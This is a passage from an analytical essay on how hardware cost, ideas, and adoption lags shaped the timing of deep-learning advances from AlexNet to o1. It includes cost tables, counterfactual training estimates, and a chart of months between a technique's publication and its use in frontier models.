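The $12 billion estimate is low in one respect, because it spreads the price of each machine over seven years of use. Producing the model within a year would have required building about 470 Titans, at a cost of about $46 billion in 2012 dollars, and supplying them with 3.8 gigawatts of power.

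The essay also misstates the fall in the cost of a calculation from 1946 to 2012 as 719 trillion-fold. Its own totals imply about 750 billion-fold. That is a fall by a factor of about 1.5 per year, compared with about 1.4 per year since 2012. Brown and Fogelson's contrast with a "mere 114-fold" fall since 2012 makes hardware progress look as though it had nearly stopped because it compares 66 years with 14.

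Their argument depends heavily on the choice of model. The table applies their prices to two smaller models, with 2018 prices estimated by assuming a steady fall between 2012 and 2026. All costs are in today's money.

| Model | Training FLOP | 1946 | 2012 | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10^21 | $90,000 trillion | $120,000 | $16,000 | $1,000 |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | $28 million trillion | $38 million | $5 million | $330,000 |
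| Claude Opus | 10^26 | $9 billion trillion | $12 billion | $1.6 billion | $105 million |

These prices cover one successful run on a fully used machine and exclude staff and failures. Even so, hardware clearly ruled out all three models in 1946. In 2012 it ruled out only the largest, and only for those without the budget of a government or a giant company. The cost of computation cannot explain why nobody trained GPT-2 between 2012 and 2018.

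Brown and Fogelson accept that some key algorithms were missing, but argue that researchers would have found them sooner with more compute, because impressive results would have shown which directions were promising and attracted people and money. They cite Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr, who complained in 1990 that slow computers kept neural networks small. This part of the argument is plausible but much harder to check than the cost of an ENIAC.

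### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argues that the kind of hardware matters as well as its speed. She uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

For decades, neural networks lacked suitable hardware. They consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which suit parallel chips, but ordinary processors work largely in sequence. Researchers had argued since the early 1980s that neural networks needed massively parallel machines, and some designed special chips. But demand was too low to pay for the development of such chips, and general-purpose processors became about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010, so a special design risked becoming outdated soon after its release. GPUs, the parallel chips that finally suited neural networks, came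 from the video-game industry. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network on unlabelled images, and a year later another group did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Software also made some approaches easier to pursue than others. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers favoured LISP and Prolog, which suited logical rules but made neural networks awkward to program. Yann LeCun worked around this in the 1980s with a simulator he had helped to write. In *Deep Learning Hardware*, an address to chip designers, LeCun (2019) said that the available hardware and software tools had greatly influenced research on neural networks.

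AlexNet's date looks partly accidental because it depended on parallel chips that gamers had paid for. Without that market, deep learning might have arrived later. It might have arrived earlier if someone had funded neural chips in the 1990s as generously as IBM funded the chess chips for Deep Blue, though transistors were so much larger then that the networks would still have been small.

The weakness of Hooker's hardware lottery argument is that the losing ideas are hard to judge. Her modern example is the capsule network, a computer vision design that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors and badly on GPUs. It may be a good idea on the wrong chip or just a mediocre idea, and nobody can tell until someone runs a fair test. The argument also can't explain delays after the right chips were on sale, such as the two years when GPUs and ImageNet were both available but nobody had combined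 them.

### GPT-2 on a 2005 supercomputer

The blogger Dynomight approaches the question from the other end, by asking whether an old machine could have trained a known model. The machine is BlueGene/L, which IBM built for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, at a cost of $290 million. From November 2005 it ran at 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP per second. GPT-2 took roughly 10^21 FLOP, so

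10^21 / (2.8 × 10^14) ≈ 3.6 million seconds ≈ 41 days

The division is correct, but both numbers are uncertain. OpenAI never published GPT-2's training compute, and Dynomight's figure is a rounded compromise between estimates that differ by a factor of 13. The speed is what BlueGene/L reached on the benchmark used to rank supercomputers, which suits such machines unusually well. BlueGene/L's theoretical peak was about 3.7 × 10^14. The last column below uses a quarter of that peak, the fraction Brown and Fogelson assume for Titan.

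| Basis of the estimate | FLOP | Days at benchmark speed | Days at a quarter of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 6ND rule, one pass over the text | 1.9 × 10^20 | 8 | 24 |
| Unsourced claim of two days on 256 Google chips | 8 × 10^20 | 33 | 101 |
| Dynomight's round figure | 10^21 | 41 | 126 |
| A model of the same size trained on 14 times more text | 2.5 × 10^21 | 103 | 315 |

A run of one to ten months would still have been feasible, so the conclusion holds. The calculation leaves out some of the difficulty, because BlueGene/L had over 100,000 slow processors and nobody had software for training one network across so many.

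A reader commenting on the post doubted that there was enough text in 2005. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Google had far more, since it processed a trillion words of web text for the word counts it released in 2006, but Livermore did not have Google's text. Livermore would also have needed a different way to find good pages, because OpenAI used links that Reddit users had upvoted, and Reddit opened only in June 2005.

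The largest assumption is that the transformer was already known, since GPT-2's 10^21 FLOP is the compute needed with that design. The loss curves that Gundlach's group fitted to LSTMs and transformers suggest that an LSTM would need roughly 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP to match a transformer trained with 10^21, which is nearly 150 years on BlueGene/L. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the very small models used to fit the curves, but even if it is ten times too high, the 2005 machine was fast enough only with the transformer, which was not published until 2017.

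Testing the transformer took relatively little compute. The published experiments in the transformer paper used roughly 10^20 FLOP, or about two weeks on BlueGene/L at a quarter of its peak speed. A laboratory with that machine could therefore have discovered the transformer in 2005 if it had known what to look for.

### The 1989 digit reader with modern methods

Andrej Karpathy (2022) rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network for reading postcode digits, which had 9,760 weights, and then improved it using what researchers had learned in the following 33 years. The original images seem to be lost, so he shrank digits from the later MNIST collection to the same 16 × 16 pixels and used the same number of them. Before the improvements, his copy misread 4.09% of the test digits, compared with 5.00% in the original paper.

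He then made the following changes one after another, keeping each:

| Version | Training digits | Passes through the data | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 7,291 | 23 | 4.09% |
| Modern loss function for classification | 7,291 | 23 | 4.38% |
| AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser | 7,291 | 23 | 3.59% |
| Images shifted by up to one pixel | 7,291 | 60 | 2.19% |
| Dropout, with ReLU in place of tanh | 7,291 | 80 | 1.59% |
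| Rebuilt 1989 network, more data | 50,000 | 100 | 2.74% |
| All the modern methods, more data | 50,000 | Not stated | 1.25% |

Better methods alone removed about 60% of the errors, and seven times more data alone removed about a third. The progress since 1989 that came from better methods was limited by ideas, some of them very simple. For example, shifting a picture by one pixel didn't require a GPU.

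The other inventions Karpathy tried after that, including a tiny vision transformer, didn't help. He points out that many later inventions, such as residual connections, matter only in much larger networks, and concludes that a time traveller to 1989 would soon have needed a bigger computer.

The training times support the case for hardware more strongly than Karpathy's summary does. The original run took three days on a Sun workstation, and his laptop repeated it in 90 seconds. His best recipe on the old data would have taken the Sun nearly 12 days. Training on the larger dataset for 100 passes would have processed 30 times as many examples as the 1989 run and taken the Sun about three months. A researcher in 1989 who knew the winning recipe could have trained the 1.59% network in under two weeks, but one who had to search for it could have completed only about 30 runs of that length in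 a year. Karpathy could do several hundred short runs in a day.

The AT&T group where LeCun worked soon decided that it had too few training digits and that its test set was too small. At a 3% error rate, the network missed only 60 test digits, so small improvements were hard to distinguish from luck. The same caution applies to Karpathy's table, where the modern loss function's apparent harm amounts to a handful of digits.

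### GPT-3 in 2019 and ChatGPT in 2018

Claims that the more recent advances could have come earlier are mainly from the people who made them. Jakob Uszkoreit, who proposed building a network from self-attention, thinks Google could realistically have had GPT-3, or even GPT-3.5, in 2019 or perhaps 2020. OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020, so that part of the claim is modest. GPT-3.5 finished training at the beginning of 2022, so he is suggesting it could have come about two years earlier.

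Google had the text, the chips and the transformer's inventors. Around the time the transformer paper came out, Noam Shazeer suggested to Google executives that the company abandon its search index and train one enormous transformer instead. Łukasz Kaiser, another of the paper's eight authors, recalls that even he found the idea ridiculous. Mat Kelcey, a colleague who had told one of the eight about self-attention, doubted that the transformer would work. Uszkoreit, who is more confident in hindsight, told Ars Technica (2024) that the team had not foreseen ChatGPT and had not been confident that the technology would make a compelling product.

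Google also had more to lose than OpenAI from releasing an unreliable chatbot. Illia Polosukhin, who helped build the first transformers, told CNBC that OpenAI had "very little to lose by opening this up". So some of the delay came from a business decision by a company that had the technology, and faster research would not have prevented it.

John Schulman, who led the work on ChatGPT, has apparently gone further and said that a chatbot of that standard could have been built in 2018 or 2019. The remark circulates in a machine-made transcript, so his exact words and conditions are uncertain, but the claim can still be checked for obvious obstacles. At the interpolated prices above, GPT-3's training compute would have cost about $5 million in 2018. The web text was public. People could have written and edited example conversations at any time, and a team with hindsight could have used DPO instead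 of reinforcement learning. There are two main doubts. OpenAI has not published GPT-3.5's training compute, and the software for splitting such a large model across many GPUs was still primitive.

Schulman's own account is evidence against the claim that anyone would have built such a chatbot in 2018. He told Patel in 2024 that he already believed in scaling when OpenAI finished GPT-2, but "wasn't completely sold" on the idea that it would revolutionise everything. He and his team changed what they worked on only after GPT-3. If one of the best-placed people in the field needed to see GPT-3 first, an outsider with $5 million in 2018 had little reason to spend it on a chatbot.

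### How few GPUs the breakthroughs used

Sutskever, who co-wrote the AlexNet paper and later co-founded OpenAI, has cited the small scale of past breakthroughs in an argument about the present. He told Patel in November 2025 that AlexNet used two GPUs and that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64, which he said equal about two of today's GPUs. The comparison holds up, since by the speeds used earlier, 64 of the P100s that trained the transformer match less than one H100 at peak. He added that o1's reasoning was probably not the most compute-heavy work in the world either.

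He said compute was the bottleneck in the 1990s, when people had good ideas but could run only very small demonstrations, which convinced nobody. He believes that compute has since grown enough for researchers to prove most ideas without the biggest machines, and that ideas have become scarce.

Patel objected that the transformer did not become famous at once. He said people adopted it as it was shown to work at larger and larger scales, and that a laboratory with 50 ideas needs compute to find out which one is the next transformer. Sutskever agreed about the history. He has a stake in the argument, since his company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion, while public estimates put OpenAI's spending on experiments alone at $5 to $6 billion a year. His GPU counts show how little compute it took to make a discovery, but they leave out the compute it took to persuade everyone else,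 which Patel was asking about.

### A history without the transformer

Any claim that an advance could have come earlier, or that the field would have been held back without it, needs an account of what other researchers would have done instead. Paul Christiano raised this problem about the transformer in an exchange that grew out of his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky expects AI to advance in sudden jumps when somebody finds the right idea, while Christiano expects smoother progress, with rivals usually close behind. Christiano objected that nobody can determine the transformer's importance from the historical record alone, because the answer depends on which alternative history one has in mind. Attention might never have been invented, Bahdanau's version might have stayed obscure, or everyone might have used attention with LSTMs and never tried it alone.

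At a typical 2023 budget, an LSTM needs about 350 times the compute of a transformer to do equally well, according to figures from Gundlach's group. Training compute has grown about 4.4-fold a year, so the lack of the transformer or any substitute would have delayed comparable language models by at most about four years. If the transformer had then first appeared in 2023, the 350-fold gain would have been available at once, which is close to the kind of jump Yudkowsky has in mind.

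Christiano finds such long gaps implausible and therefore less informative than what actually happened. The historical record mostly supports him. Facebook published a convolutional translator that trained in parallel a month before the transformer paper, and Uszkoreit's group had already used attention without recurrence in 2016. But another team's first prototype might only have matched the LSTMs, as Google's did, and that team might have stopped there. A delay of a year or two seems more likely than six, though this is a guess.

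### What a researcher had reason to try

The difference between hindsight and foresight can be put as a bet. An experiment is worth its cost C if

p · V > C

where p is the chance that it works and V is what success would be worth. If BlueGene/L's price is spread over seven years, the 126-day version of the GPT-2 run would have used about $14 million of machine time. In hindsight p is 1 and the run looks like a bargain. Somebody in 2005 who gave it one chance in a hundred would have needed to value success at more than $1.4 billion, and nobody could have named a use for GPT-2 worth that. GPT-2 itself earned almost nothing when it did appear. People valued it for what it suggested about larger models.

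Dynomight contrasts the development of language models with the moon landing. In 1961 Americans knew the physics of getting a spacecraft to the moon and were sure they wanted to go, so the government could plan a route and pay for it. In 2000 nobody knew how to make language models much better, what that would cost, how long it would take, or how good the result would be, so people could only take small steps and follow whichever ones worked. Scaling laws later made language models more like the moon landing, because a company could estimate how good a model it would get for its money.

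In Dynomight's other comparison, the Romans had no reason to build ocean-going ships, but might have done so if they had found a chest of gold with a label saying that an island in the Atlantic held more. The equivalent for language models would be a civilisation whose only surviving record is a sentence saying that 10^21 FLOP and a lot of text are enough to train a useful text generator. Dynomight thinks, with some hesitation, that such people would build one on 2005-level hardware instead of waiting for 2018-level hardware. They would still have to reinvent the transformer, but they would know that the search was worth paying for.

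Without that sentence, researchers have to gain confidence from results. Cheaper compute allows more experiments, and promising results bring in the people and money for larger ones. The 2012 ImageNet contest started one such cycle in computer vision, and GPT-3 started another when it convinced Schulman to move his team to language models.

The loop brings Dynomight closer to Brown and Fogelson than the 41-day figure suggests. All three think cheap compute set the pace and ideas followed once experiments became affordable. They differ over how much compute that took. Brown and Fogelson estimate the cost of a complete modern model, while the loop can start with something far smaller, such as a network trained on two gaming cards in a bedroom.

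Small demonstrations may not be enough, however. Neither the cheque-reading networks of the 1990s nor the contest wins of Cireşan's laboratory persuaded most researchers. A result had to beat the established method by a wide margin on a test that critics respected, and for most of these advances, producing such a result took more compute than making the discovery. Someone who wanted to bring deep learning forward by several years would therefore have needed both the right idea and the money to run it at a scale that would convince critics.

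## From publication to use in frontier models

A technique that outperforms the alternatives in a paper may not be used in a frontier model until years later. The adoption lag is the time from a technique's publication to its first known use in a frontier model. For example, Google published the activation function SwiGLU in February 2020 and used it in its largest language model, PaLM, in April 2022, a lag of 26 months.

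### How to date first use

Barnett's dates for 36 techniques in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 are a good place to start, and most of them match the papers. He dates rotary position embedding to 3 February 2021, but the paper came out in April. Its lead author, Jianlin Su, had already been writing about position encodings on his blog, which probably explains the earlier date.

First use is harder to date. Barnett's list records which techniques Meta's Llama models used, but Meta was often not the first to use them. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) credits SwiGLU to PaLM and rotary embeddings to GPT-Neo, an open model. GPT-Neo models were well below the frontier, but PaLM was not, and *TinyLlama* (2024) lists PaLM among the users of rotary embeddings.

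The third case is RMSNorm, which Biao Zhang and Rico Sennrich published in October 2019. It simplifies layer normalisation by rescaling the numbers in a vector without first shifting their mean to zero:

RMSNorm(x) = g · x / √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d)

where d is the length of the vector and g is a learned scale. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, introduced Google's T5 about a week later, with a layer normalisation that also only rescales. They don't mention RMSNorm, so the two groups probably had the idea independently. The first large model to use it by name was DeepMind's Gopher, described in *Scaling Language Models* (2021), 26 months after publication. Dating the three techniques by the first Llama model would give lags of 40 months for RMSNorm, 36 for SwiGLU and 22 for rotary embeddings, instead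 of 0, 26 and 12.

Closed laboratories are the larger problem because they can withhold details of their models, as OpenAI did with the architecture and size of GPT-4 in its report on the model. *Who is leading in AI* (2023), which counted how often large language models adopted various innovations, warns that even published papers sometimes leave it unclear whether a model used a particular innovation. The table below therefore counts the best openly released models of their date as frontier models. This stretches the definition somewhat, because open models can trail closed ones. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for example, estimates that its model's reasoning is three to six months behind that of the best closed models.

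| Technique | What it does | Published | First known frontier use | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Uses a few of many sub-networks for each token | January 2017 | Google's GLaM, December 2021 | 59 |
| Transformer | Replaces recurrence with attention | June 2017 | GPT, June 2018 | 12 |
| ZeRO | Divides a model's training among GPUs | October 2019 | Microsoft's Turing-NLG, February 2020 | 4 |
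| RMSNorm | Rescales vectors without shifting them | October 2019 | T5, October 2019 | 0 |
| SwiGLU | Multiplies one set of activations by another | February 2020 | PaLM, April 2022 | 26 |
| Rotary position embedding | Marks word order by rotating queries and keys | April 2021 | PaLM, April 2022 | 12 |
| FlashAttention | Calculates attention with less movement of data | May 2022 | LLaMA, February 2023 | 9 |
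| Grouped-query attention | Shares keys and values among groups of heads | May 2023 | Llama 2, July 2023 | 2 |
| Multi-token prediction | Trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | April 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 8 |
| Latent attention | Stores keys and values in compressed form | May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 0 |
| Hyper-connections | Widens the residual path between layers | September 2024 | DeepSeek-V4, April 2026 | 19 |
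| Muon | Replaces the Adam optimiser for most weights | December 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 7 |

The median lag from publication to use in a frontier model is 8.5 months, and the mean is 13.2 months. Excluding mixture of experts, the mean falls to 9 months. Any of these lags could be overestimated, because a closed laboratory may have used the technique earlier without disclosing it.

Some lags depend on what counts as the technique. Grouped-query attention has a lag of only two months, but it is a compromise between ordinary attention and multi-query attention, in which all the heads share one set of keys and values. Noam Shazeer published multi-query attention in November 2019, and PaLM used it 29 months later. Latent attention has a lag of zero because DeepSeek announced it in the report on the model that used it, though the company must have had it for some time before that.

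A company could be slow to adopt a technique even when its inventor worked there. Shazeer co-wrote the mixture-of-experts paper and wrote the SwiGLU paper while at Google, but Google took 59 months to build a frontier language model with mixture of experts and 26 months to build one with SwiGLU.

### The transformer after June 2017

When Google published the transformer, it was already the best published system for translating English into German, so its adoption lag in translation was zero. The 12 months in the table are the time until someone trained a transformer as a general language model.

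Soon after "Attention Is All You Need" came out, Ilya Sutskever, who had known the transformer team at Google, suggested that his OpenAI colleague Alec Radford work on transformers. OpenAI released GPT in June 2018, and Google followed in October with BERT, which learned by filling in hidden words. Google began using transformers in its translation product in 2018 and BERT in its search engine in 2019.

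Researchers had noticed the transformer well before GPT. In December 2017 the team presented a poster at the year's main machine-learning conference, and a crowd was still there after four hours, when security staff told everyone to leave. The people involved disagree about why Google did not do more with the transformer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, doubts that anyone at Google realised what the paper meant. Jakob Uszkoreit, a member of the team, says they understood its importance and that the real question is why the company did not act on it. Aidan Gomez, another of its eight members, blamed the company for failing to modernise. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has argued that letting others go first may have worked out better, because Google could do more once the public had seen how such a system behaved.

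All of them have a stake in the answer, since Altman runs a rival, Gomez left to found one, and Pichai was defending his own decision. Illia Polosukhin gave a more technical reason when he described his earlier work on question answering. A system on Google's search page must respond within milliseconds, so it has to use little computation. That would have delayed a large transformer in search even if every executive had believed in it, but it does not explain why Google had no separate chatbot.

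### Retesting at larger scale

Most papers test a technique on small models, but a developer about to spend millions wants to see it work on a large one. Barnett notes that only some of the papers in his catalogue include large-scale tests. One clear example of a repeated test in his catalogue is fill-in-the-middle training, in which a model learns to complete a gap from the text on both sides. OpenAI published the method in July 2022. In June 2024 DeepSeek published its own validation, which by Barnett's estimates used about a third more compute than OpenAI's experiments.

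The optimiser Muon shows what such retesting can turn up. For each weight matrix, Muon takes a running average of recent gradients, M, and splits it into its singular value decomposition:

M = U Σ Vᵀ

U and V hold directions, and Σ holds a strength for each direction. Muon replaces M with U Vᵀ, which sets every strength to 1. If the gradient is 100 times stronger in one direction than in another, an update proportional to the gradient moves the weights 100 times further in the first direction, but Muon moves them equally far in both.

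Calculating the decomposition exactly would be slow, so Muon repeats a formula that uses only matrix multiplications. The formula changes each strength s to

a·s + b·s³ + c·s⁵

With DeepSeek's final settings of 2, −1.5 and 0.5, a strength of 0.5 becomes 0.83 after one step and 1.00 after two. Strengths close to zero need more steps, so DeepSeek first runs eight steps with more aggressive settings.

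Keller Jordan and his collaborators developed the Muon optimiser on small models and described it in December 2024. Two months later, Jingyuan Liu and colleagues at the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that training larger models with Muon also required weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, and a different scale for the updates. Moonshot then used Muon to train the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, released in July 2025. At that size, the attention scores kept growing, which can push softmax towards giving nearly all the weight to one token. Moonshot's QK-Clip scales down the query and key matrices when the scores get too large. *Motif 3* (2026), the report on a Korean model, describes the same growth under Muon, and the model uses the same remedy. DeepSeek normalises the queries and keys instead.

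These faults were unlikely to appear in a small test. Faster researchers could have found the remedies sooner, but only after someone had run a model large enough to need them.

### The cost of a failed run

Touvron and colleagues trained the largest LLaMA model for about 21 days on 2,048 GPUs, or about a million GPU-hours. If a new component fails late in such a run, the developer may lose most of that compute. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro put much more compute at risk. It used about 49 billion active parameters for each of 33 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, which counts six FLOP per active parameter per token, that took roughly 10^25 FLOP, about 30 times as much as GPT-3.

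Hyper-connections waited partly because of this risk. Researchers at ByteDance published them in September 2024 as an extension of the residual connection, x + f(x). Instead of one vector, hyper-connections keep several parallel copies and mix them at every layer:

X_next = B X + C · f(A X)

X holds the copies (four in DeepSeek-V4). A combines them into one input for the layer f, C spreads the result back over the copies, and B mixes the old copies with each other. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that training often became unstable when many such layers were stacked. A likely reason is that the effects of B multiply from layer to layer. If every B stretched some combination of the copies by 10%, the 61 layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would stretch it 335-fold.

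DeepSeek's solution, published at the end of December 2025, forces the entries of B to be non-negative and every row and column to add up to 1, so multiplying by B cannot make a vector longer. To enforce this, the program divides each column by its sum, then each row by its sum, and repeats this 20 times. DeepSeek used the constrained version in V4, which was released on 24 April 2026 according to its model card (DeepSeek, 2026). So 15 of the 19 months in the table passed before anyone had published a stable version for large models, and the other four passed afterwards.

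Even so, V4's loss sometimes jumped during training, and restoring an earlier copy of the model helped only until the next jump. DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, which the choice of experts seemed to make worse. One fix was to choose the experts using weights from slightly earlier in training, which added about 20% to the training time while it was switched on. The other was to cap the activations. DeepSeek says it does not fully understand why either works.

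The company also limited the number of new risks. It kept multi-token prediction unchanged because it had worked in V3. It kept the older AdamW optimiser for the embeddings and the final layer, and rescaled Muon's updates so that it could reuse its old settings. It trained with full attention for the first trillion tokens before switching to the new sparse attention.

### Missing software

RMSNorm takes a few lines of code, but Muon takes much more because it needs a whole weight matrix at once and large models split their matrices across many GPUs. According to *Motif 3*, an earlier Muon implementation rebuilt each matrix on every GPU involved and repeated the same calculation on each. The Motif team wrote a version that gives each matrix to a single GPU, and DeepSeek adapted ZeRO for the same purpose. DeepSeek also wrote special code for its new residual connections and attention, since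 the standard building blocks would have broken its model into hundreds of small operations.

Adoption is much easier when the software already exists. Touvron and colleagues took their memory-saving attention from a public library, xformers, which draws on FlashAttention for the backward pass. This let them use the technique nine months after its publication without writing the code themselves. Faster researchers could probably shorten the lag from missing software more than any other kind, since writing and testing such code takes a lot of labour but little training compute.

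### Secrecy

A company that keeps a technique to itself delays everyone else, and there is no public record of the delay until somebody publishes. One example is the cap on SwiGLU activations in DeepSeek-V4, which DeepSeek credits to a 2025 publication by OpenAI. SwiGLU multiplies two sets of numbers, so a large value in both gives a very large product. DeepSeek limits one set to between −10 and 10 and the other to at most 10, so no product exceeds 100 in size. SwiGLU had been public since 2020, and OpenAI has not said how long it had been using the cap.

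Outsiders have widely reported that GPT-4 used mixture of experts, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. Confirmation would not change the table, because Google had described GLaM, also a mixture-of-experts model, before GPT-4's release. It would change estimates of how quickly rivals adopted the technique, because developers of open models had little public evidence in 2023 that the best closed model used it.

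### Gains too small to notice

Gundlach's group measured a compute-equivalent gain of 1.17 for a newer activation function, which lowers the loss by only about 0.8% under Kaplan's scaling law. A slightly better learning rate or a lucky starting point could hide such a difference in a small experiment.

A small gain can go unnoticed even in a famous model such as T5. Raffel and colleagues replaced full layer normalisation with rescaling alone, moved the normalisation to a different position in the network, and changed how the model represents word order. These changes had little to do with the questions they were studying, so they left it to later work to test the effects. The 2019 paper therefore showed that rescaling alone worked, but not whether it was better than full layer normalisation.

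Developers had good reason to be sceptical of reported gains of a few percent, since many were noise. In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested many published modifications of the transformer under the same conditions and found that most did not meaningfully improve it.

The same gain is worth more in a larger run. A factor of 1.17 cuts compute by about 15%, or about three of the 21 days it took to train LLaMA's largest model. For someone training for an hour on one GPU, the saving would hardly justify an afternoon's work.

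### Have the lags shortened?

The lags look shorter for recent techniques in the table. The median is 12 months for the six techniques published before 2022 and 7.5 months for the six published since then. Recent models also adopted some techniques quickly that aren't in the table, such as DeepSeek's constrained hyper-connections, which were used in V4 four months after publication.

Most of the difference arises because newer techniques have had less time to show long lags. A technique published in December 2024 can show a lag of at most 22 months by October 2026. If Muon had needed as long as mixture of experts, it would not enter the table until November 2029. A fairer comparison counts only lags of up to 24 months, which removes SwiGLU and mixture of experts from the older group. The median of the remaining four is 8 months, almost the same as for the newer group. The table has too few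 techniques to show whether the lag has really grown or shrunk.

The timing of large training runs also limits how short the lags can get. DeepSeek released V2 on 7 May 2024, a week after Meta's researchers published multi-token prediction, so the technique had to wait for V3 in December. Muon appeared in the month of V3's release and reached a DeepSeek model only with V4, 16 months later. If two releases are 16 months apart, a technique published at a random time between them waits eight months on average, even if the developer decides to use it immediately. In practice the wait is longer, because the developer has to settle most of the design before training starts.

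General use of a method also comes later than its first use. Kimi K2 used Muon 7 months after its publication, DeepSeek-V4 after 16 months and Motif 3 after 20. Measuring how fast the whole field improves requires the later dates as well as the first.

### Techniques that nobody adopted

Barnett started from finished models and worked backwards to the papers, so the table includes only techniques that developers used. The average lag therefore measures how long successful techniques took to reach frontier models. It is a poor forecast for a new paper, because most likely no frontier model will ever use its technique.

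Suppose researchers publish 100 techniques in a year and frontier models eventually adopt 10 of them, with a median lag of 8.5 months. That median describes only the 10, because the other 90 have no lag to measure. It also can't distinguish a bad technique from a good one that hasn't been adopted yet. For example, DeepSeek and Peking University published Engram, a memory module for language models, in early 2026. DeepSeek left it out of V4 and reportedly intends it for the next version, so it has no measurable lag yet and may never have one.

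Counting adoptions has a similar weakness. *Who is leading in AI* credits 14 innovations to Google, 5 to OpenAI and 3 to Meta, and finds 55, 19 and 13 adoptions of them, respectively, in large language models, or about four per innovation for each company. The study calls its choice of innovations somewhat arbitrary, and a list that included failures would give lower averages.

A better measure would start from all the techniques published in a given year and record the share adopted in frontier models within one year, two years and so on. It would include techniques that were never adopted, and it would treat recent ones fairly because a one-year-old technique would count only towards the one-year figure. The adoption dates would still be incomplete as long as the leading companies keep their methods secret.

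## How the calendar time divides between waiting and ideas

Adoption lags start at publication, and the time before publication makes up most of each chain. The table below collects the months for all the advances timed so far. It uses a strict list of prerequisites, which includes only what a competent group could not have done without. The last column gives waiting time on a loose list, which adds other things the teams used:

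- ReLU and dropout for AlexNet
- Cho's recurrent encoder-decoder for attention
- layer normalisation for the transformer
- GPT-2 for Kaplan's scaling laws and for RLHF on text
- training text on GPT-3's scale for Chinchilla
- GPT-4 for o1

| Advance | Interval | Months | Waiting | Unused | Working | Unused or working | Waiting, loose list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | December 1989 to October 2012 | 274 | 234 | 24 | 16 | | 271 |
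| Attention | October 2012 to September 2014 | 23 | 12 | 8 | 3 | | 20 |
| Transformer | September 2014 to June 2017 | 33 | 15 | 6 | 12 | | 22 |
| Kaplan's scaling laws | December 2017 to January 2020 | 25 | 0 | | | 25 | 14 |
| Chinchilla | January 2020 to March 2022 | 26 | 0 | | | 26 | 4 |
| RLHF, up to ChatGPT | September 2011 to November 2022 | 134 | 53 | 23 | 58 | | 61 |
| Reasoning models, up to o1 | May 2017 to September 2024 | 88 | 36 | | | 52 | 41 |
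| Total | | 603 | 350 | 61 | 89 | 103 | 433 |

If a project's start date isn't recorded, the table combines unused and working time in one column. The RLHF row gives the total time for five steps, and the reasoning row gives the total for chain-of-thought prompting, STaR and o1.

Waiting takes up 58% of the calendar time on the strict list and 72% on the loose one. AlexNet's 23 years contain two thirds of all the waiting time on the strict list. Leaving AlexNet out lowers the shares to 35% and 49%, a bigger change than switching between lists makes. Most of the waiting came before 2012.

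The loose list counts some of the teams' own work, such as dropout, as waiting, but its figure for o1 is better because GPT-4 was probably a prerequisite.

On the strict list, 61 months are clearly unused. Counting all 103 undivided months as unused would raise that to 164, or 27% of the total. On the loose list, only 23 months are clearly unused, all of them before the 2017 paper in which a simulated robot learned to do backflips.

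The rows overlap, so the totals count some months more than once. January 2019, for example, falls in three rows. The period from December 1989 to September 2024 is 417 months, not 603.

### The chain without unused time

A sum of gaps also can't show how much sooner o1 would have appeared if nobody had ever left a ready idea alone. That takes the same calculation that Kelley and Walker used for construction projects:

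earliest date = max(hardware date, data date, earliest dates of the results needed) + least working time

The calculation below starts from AlexNet's real date, October 2012. For the minimum working time, it mostly uses the time the teams took, or the whole gap between two models where no better estimate is known. For the encoder-decoder and chain-of-thought prompting, it assumes three months, the time Bahdanau's project took. These are guesses, and changing one would shift every later date that depends on it.

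The transformer, for example, needed attention, residual connections and a GPU with enough memory. Attention could have existed by April 2013. Residual connections needed no new chip, so even a year of work after AlexNet would have produced them by October 2013. The K40, which had enough memory, went on sale in late 2013, taken here as November. That is the latest of the three dates, and adding 12 months of work gives November 2014.

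| Step | Last thing to arrive | Working (months) | Earliest date | Actual date | Months gained | Unused time added up so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | AlexNet, October 2012 | 3 | January 2013 | October 2013 | 9 | 0 |
| Attention | Encoder-decoder, January 2013 | 3 | April 2013 | September 2014 | 17 | 8 |
| Transformer | K40, November 2013 | 12 | November 2014 | June 2017 | 31 | 14 |
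| GPT | Transformer, November 2014 | 12 | November 2015 | June 2018 | 31 | 14 |
| GPT-2 | GPT, November 2015 | 8 | July 2016 | February 2019 | 31 | 14 |
| GPT-3 | Affordable compute, June 2018 | 15 | September 2019 | May 2020 | 8 | 14 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | GPT-3, September 2019 | 3 | December 2019 | January 2022 | 25 | 31 |
| STaR | Chain-of-thought prompting, December 2019 | 2 | February 2020 | March 2022 | 25 | 31 |
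| o1, strict list | STaR, February 2020 | 25 | March 2022 | September 2024 | 30 | 36 |
| o1, loose list | GPT-4, August 2022 | 25 | September 2024 | September 2024 | 0 | 31 |

The recalculated chain reaches GPT-2 in July 2016, 31 months ahead of history. It then loses 23 of those months to waiting for cheaper chips, because the calculation assumes that nobody would have paid more than the roughly $5 million that GPT-3's training compute would have cost in 2018. A transformer invented any time up to October 2016 would have led to GPT-3 on the same date.

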